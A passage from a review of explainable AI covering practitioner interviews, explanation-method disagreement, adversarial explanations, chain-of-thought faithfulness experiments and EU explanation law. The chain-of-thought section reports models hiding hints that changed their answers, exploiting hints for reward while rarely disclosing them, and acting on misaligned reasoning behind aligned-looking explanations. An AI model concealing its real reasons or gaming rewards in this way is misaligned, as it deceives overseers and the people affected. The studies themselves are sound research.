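For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and asked who was involved in making models understandable. They distinguish people who build models, people who check them (such as doctors or auditors), and "consumers" who use the output. The consumers were often employees of the same company, which fits the earlier finding that explanations mostly stay inside the organization.

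But Hong and colleagues also describe how an explanation can reach an affected person indirectly. The head of AI at a bank told them that the bank's representatives must be able to justify a refusal to the customer. The representatives also want to know how to turn a refusal into an approval, because they have an interest in granting more loans. The explanation the customer gets then depends on what the representative understood and chose to pass on.

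The clearest challenge to the pattern comes from *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024), for which Habiba, Habib and colleagues asked 14 practitioners at 11 companies about their target audience. Eight named engineers and other technical staff, seven named end users, and one of these practitioners named both. The split is nearly even, although "end user" again covers a mixture of people, and one of the seven was thinking of business teams and regulators. But five of the seven had no standard practice for explaining anything to end users, and ten of the 14 practitioners reported difficulty communicating with non-technical people.

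Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 practitioners and academics who work on language models. They asked about motives, methods and problems but did not ask systematically who received the explanations, so their results can't confirm or refute the pattern. But the results suggest one reason for it, because 11 of the 15 considered their current methods insufficient for their goals, and specialists who are dissatisfied with an explanation have good reason not to send it to a customer.

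In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) report similar findings from a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners. Fifteen had difficulty explaining results to end users, and 15 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Feature importance was still the most popular type of method, used by 24 respondents. Eighteen had chosen their method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, while only ten cited rigorous research behind it. Bhatt and colleagues had said in their slides that SHAP was popular only because it was convenient.

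The most recent interviews come from journalism. In *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product managers at nine news organisations, including the BBC and *Der Spiegel*. They based some of their questions on Bhatt et al. (2020) and asked about explanations for both staff and readers. No organisation reported using explainability algorithms. Three had internal dashboards, which helped engineers discuss the recommendations with editors. One had given readers generic explanations, such as that an article was about their area.

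Explanations therefore mostly stayed inside these organisations too, although editors were a more important audience than in the earlier interviews. The main reasons Bhatt and colleagues had heard were technical obstacles, whereas several news staff doubted that readers wanted explanations at all. One recalled that only one person, a student, had asked about the recommender in its first year. Another worried about complaints from readers and saw no reason to "poke the bear". Few complaints are weak evidence of satisfaction, since readers may not know that an algorithm chose their articles. A poor article recommendation also does far less harm than a refused loan, so Kareem and colleagues' results don't easily apply to credit.

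Developers of large language models also use explanations internally. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that turns a model's internal activity into readable text. The AI company Anthropic used it to audit one of its models before release. Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that monitors which inspect internal activity directly are becoming more urgent, because more capable models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. As in the interviews, these explanations serve the developer, but they don't replicate the interviews because they are one company's statements about different techniques.

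## What experiments and a European court ruling say about transparency claims

An organisation that calls its system explainable may mean that it uses explanation tools, that its explanations are faithful, or that affected people can understand and contest its decisions. These claims are easy to confuse because an organisation could offer the same chart of SHAP scores to support any of them, even though the chart is good evidence only that it uses SHAP.

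If the hypothetical lender computes and stores Shapley values for every refusal, it can truthfully say that it uses explainable AI, even if the values give a misleading picture of the model and no applicant ever sees them. An explanation consisting of several thousand lines of code can be faithful but useless to an applicant. Many of the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed could have claimed to use explanation tools, but the other two claims need different evidence.

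### When explanation methods disagree

If two methods explain the same prediction differently, a company cannot show that its explanation is faithful just by naming the method it used. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often such methods disagree. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who used them at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

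The data scientists did not expect the scores themselves to match, since the methods use different scales. They cared about which features came top, in what order, and in which direction each feature pushed the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures, of which the simplest is

feature agreement = (number of features that appear in both top-k lists) / k.

If two lists of the top five features have three features in common, their agreement is 0.6. Stricter versions count a shared feature only if it also has the same rank, the same direction, or both.

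They then compared six methods, including LIME and a form of SHAP, on data about criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and images. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, ten of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced negatively correlated rankings, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, which had 20 features, compared with seven in the defendants' data. On the news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

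When the features were whole regions of an image, LIME and SHAP shared about 95% of their top regions. But two methods that score individual pixels had a correlation of only 0.001. How much methods disagree therefore depends a good deal on the data and on what counts as a feature.

Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, and asked which they would rely on. Participants often chose a method because of its theory or publication date, or because its result matched their intuition. The paper reports that 86% of responses described either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements. That figure comes from only 14 people who had met the problem at work, of whom seven had personal rules of thumb and five had no solution.

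Explanation methods can disagree even when none of them has made a mistake. In the loan example, the score for income varied without any miscalculation. Agreement between methods doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. If a company did this, the agreement would partly result from that training, and an auditor would still have to compare the explanations with the model's behaviour.

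### When the explainer has something to hide

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) base their argument on the difference between cooperative contexts, where the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it want the same thing, and adversarial contexts, where their interests conflict. An engineer looking for a fault can try several explanation methods and keep the most revealing result, while a lender that expects a complaint has reason to keep the least revealing one.

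They start from the claim that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision that a method could discover. Every explanation method requires choices, and in an adversarial context the company makes them. It can choose the method and its settings, influence the exact shape of the model's decision boundary, and sometimes choose which people the method compares the applicant with. Each choice can look reasonable, so the recipient cannot tell whether the company made it for its own benefit.

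Bordt and colleagues illustrate this by applying four explanation methods to one prediction from a model trained on income data. SHAP gave a large weight to the first of the 12 features, while DiCE, a counterfactual method, gave the most weight to the ninth. The hypothetical lender could also choose its explanation. To avoid discussing its income rule, it could compare the applicant with someone who has an income of 35 and debts of 5. Her income would then score 0, even though every number the lender gave would be true.

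An outside examiner may not be able to prevent this. According to Bordt and colleagues, she can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision. If she has enough access to do more, they think she would do better to test the decisions directly. For example, an examiner who could run applications through the lender's model could change only the applicant's ethnic group and see whether the outcome changed. Where society is unwilling to give companies any discretion, Bordt and colleagues think it should forbid black-box models and require models that people can understand without post-hoc explanations.

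This argument shows that companies can mislead people, but not how often they do. Cooperative and adversarial contexts can also overlap. The bank representatives described to Hong and colleagues knew that lenders earn money from loans. A lender may therefore give honest advice about debts and still have a strong reason to hide discrimination. Applicants could then rely on its explanations to learn how to get a loan, but not to judge whether the refusal was fair.

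### When a language model gives its reasons

Large language models can explain their answers fluently and still leave out what influenced them. They seem to offer the kind of explanation that Mittelstadt and colleagues wanted, because a person can ask why one outcome occurred instead of another, get a short answer and ask a follow-up question. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, called a *chain of thought*, which can have the same omissions.

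Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and checking whether the model's reasoning mentioned them. Young reports their main results in *Lie to Me* (2026). When a hint had changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39%. Further training that rewarded correct outcomes improved this only modestly before the gains levelled off. When training made a model exploit hints to earn more reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

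Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters are publicly available. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with hints towards a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed that answer. Young counted a model as influenced only if it switched to the answer in the hint. This happened 10,276 times with text hints, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

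Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own previous answer.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Classifying the same answers a different way raised Young's overall figure to 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the earlier experiment, probably because Young's hints were more explicit and the standard for acknowledgement was looser. The provider may also have updated the model in between. The experiments are therefore better evidence that omissions are common than of their rate in any particular product.

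Young searched the reasoning texts and final answers for keywords and found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. A keyword search is crude, but the gap is very large. This is the most relevant result for an affected person, who may well see only the final answer. If a remark by a previous loan officer led a model to recommend a refusal, the letter to the applicant might mention only her debts.

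Later work suggests that no single test can establish whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (August 2026) reports that faithfulness depends on how a cue about someone's preference reaches the model. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that models can act on misaligned reasoning while giving explanations that appear aligned. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary test questions without planted hints, though models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful.

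Some researchers think such results make written reasoning look worse than it is. Young cites Baker and colleagues for the view that this reasoning can help people monitor a model even if it isn't strictly faithful. That may be enough for a developer looking for signs of misconduct across thousands of answers, but it is less useful to a refused applicant, who needs to know what decided her own case.

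### Whether explanations help people

Even a completely faithful explanation can fail to help. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices using a model. Some participants saw how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the result. Those who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting what it would do. But participants who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in.

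A broader meta-analysis also gives little reason to assume that explanations improve decisions. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (standardised difference −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This figure measures the effect of combining people with AI, not of adding explanations, but the researchers also tested whether explanations changed the result and found no significant difference.

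The participants in these experiments mostly used a model's output to make a judgement, so they were more like loan officers than loan applicants. An applicant wants to know whether to complain or what to change, and a study of apartment prices can't show whether an explanation would help her decide. The results do give reason to doubt that people benefit from an explanation simply because they have received one.

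### The ten-euro phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered what a person affected by an automated assessment is owed. A mobile phone operator had refused to give a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough. But the information the agency later gave her, which included a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

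The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to tell CK more. The agency appealed, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect, and lost in 2019. It still told her nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the court's decision, considered that the agency had done enough. CK went to court again. An expert advised the Vienna court that she needed to know which data the agency had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which it treated different data alike. The court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

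The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result (paragraph 57). Article 22 gives people the right to express a view on an automated decision and to contest it, and the Court reasoned that they can't do either properly unless they understand the reasons for the decision. The company must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data (paragraph 58).

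A complex formula alone is not enough, nor is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible (paragraph 59). But a company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining it. The Court added that the Vienna court could accept information about the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result (paragraph 62).

Under the ruling, an explanation therefore has to describe what the company actually did in a way the person can understand, and using explanation tools is not enough on its own. Applying this to CK's case, the Court said the agency had to explain any difference between its actual assessment and the result it had given her.

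The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must allow the person to check that it is accurate. The Court confirmed that people can check the personal data a company holds about them, but it did not require companies to disclose enough for people to verify the whole explanation. CK might therefore receive a clear account of the procedure and still be unable to tell whether it was true, so part of the problem that Bordt and colleagues describe remains.

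The Court's treatment of trade secrets may help with that problem. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must instead give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the affected person may see. The procedure is meant to settle access, but it also gives someone outside the company a chance to compare the explanation with the system.

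### How the ruling compares with the earlier proposals

The ruling departs from the 2017 paper in which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR does not give people a right to an explanation of individual decisions. The three had discounted Recital 71 as non-binding, but the Court used it to interpret Article 15, which is binding. The Court's position is closer to that of Selbst and Powles.

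The Court's suggestion about the form of an explanation, however, resembles the counterfactuals that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed. The judgment does not name them, so the resemblance is not evidence that they influenced it.

A single counterfactual may also be less than the Court requires. The hypothetical lender's letter about cutting debts to 5,000 would be true even if that limit applied only to one ethnic group, so the applicant can't learn from it which procedure the lender applied. A set of counterfactuals that covered income, debts and ethnic group would come much closer, but the lender might not want to provide it. National courts will have to decide how many variations are enough.

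The right still covers only fully automated decisions, but a company cannot always avoid it by having an employee sign the refusal. In *SCHUFA Holding* (December 2023), the Court had already held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

Articles 15 and 22 still had their existing wording on 21 October 2026, when the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on amending the regulation. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that the Council still had to negotiate with the other EU institutions.

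### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a separate right to an explanation, which can apply even if a person makes the final decision. Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) reproduces the original wording. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those that assess creditworthiness. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

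A refused applicant could therefore have a right to an explanation under Article 86 even if a loan officer had seriously considered her case. But an explanation of the system's role may not cover how it reached its output, so the article may require less detail about the model than the Court's ruling does. The article also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 86*.

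The right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* records. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that delays to technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had made compliance harder than expected. The new date for high-risk systems listed in Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

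The amendments left Article 86, the right to an explanation, in the Act, but its starting date is less clear than that of the main duties for high-risk systems. It covers the same systems, which suggests that it also applies only from December 2027. But it is in a separate chapter on monitoring and remedies, so postponing the rules for building and operating these systems would not necessarily postpone it. Until that is settled, the GDPR right is the safer basis for a request about a fully automated refusal.
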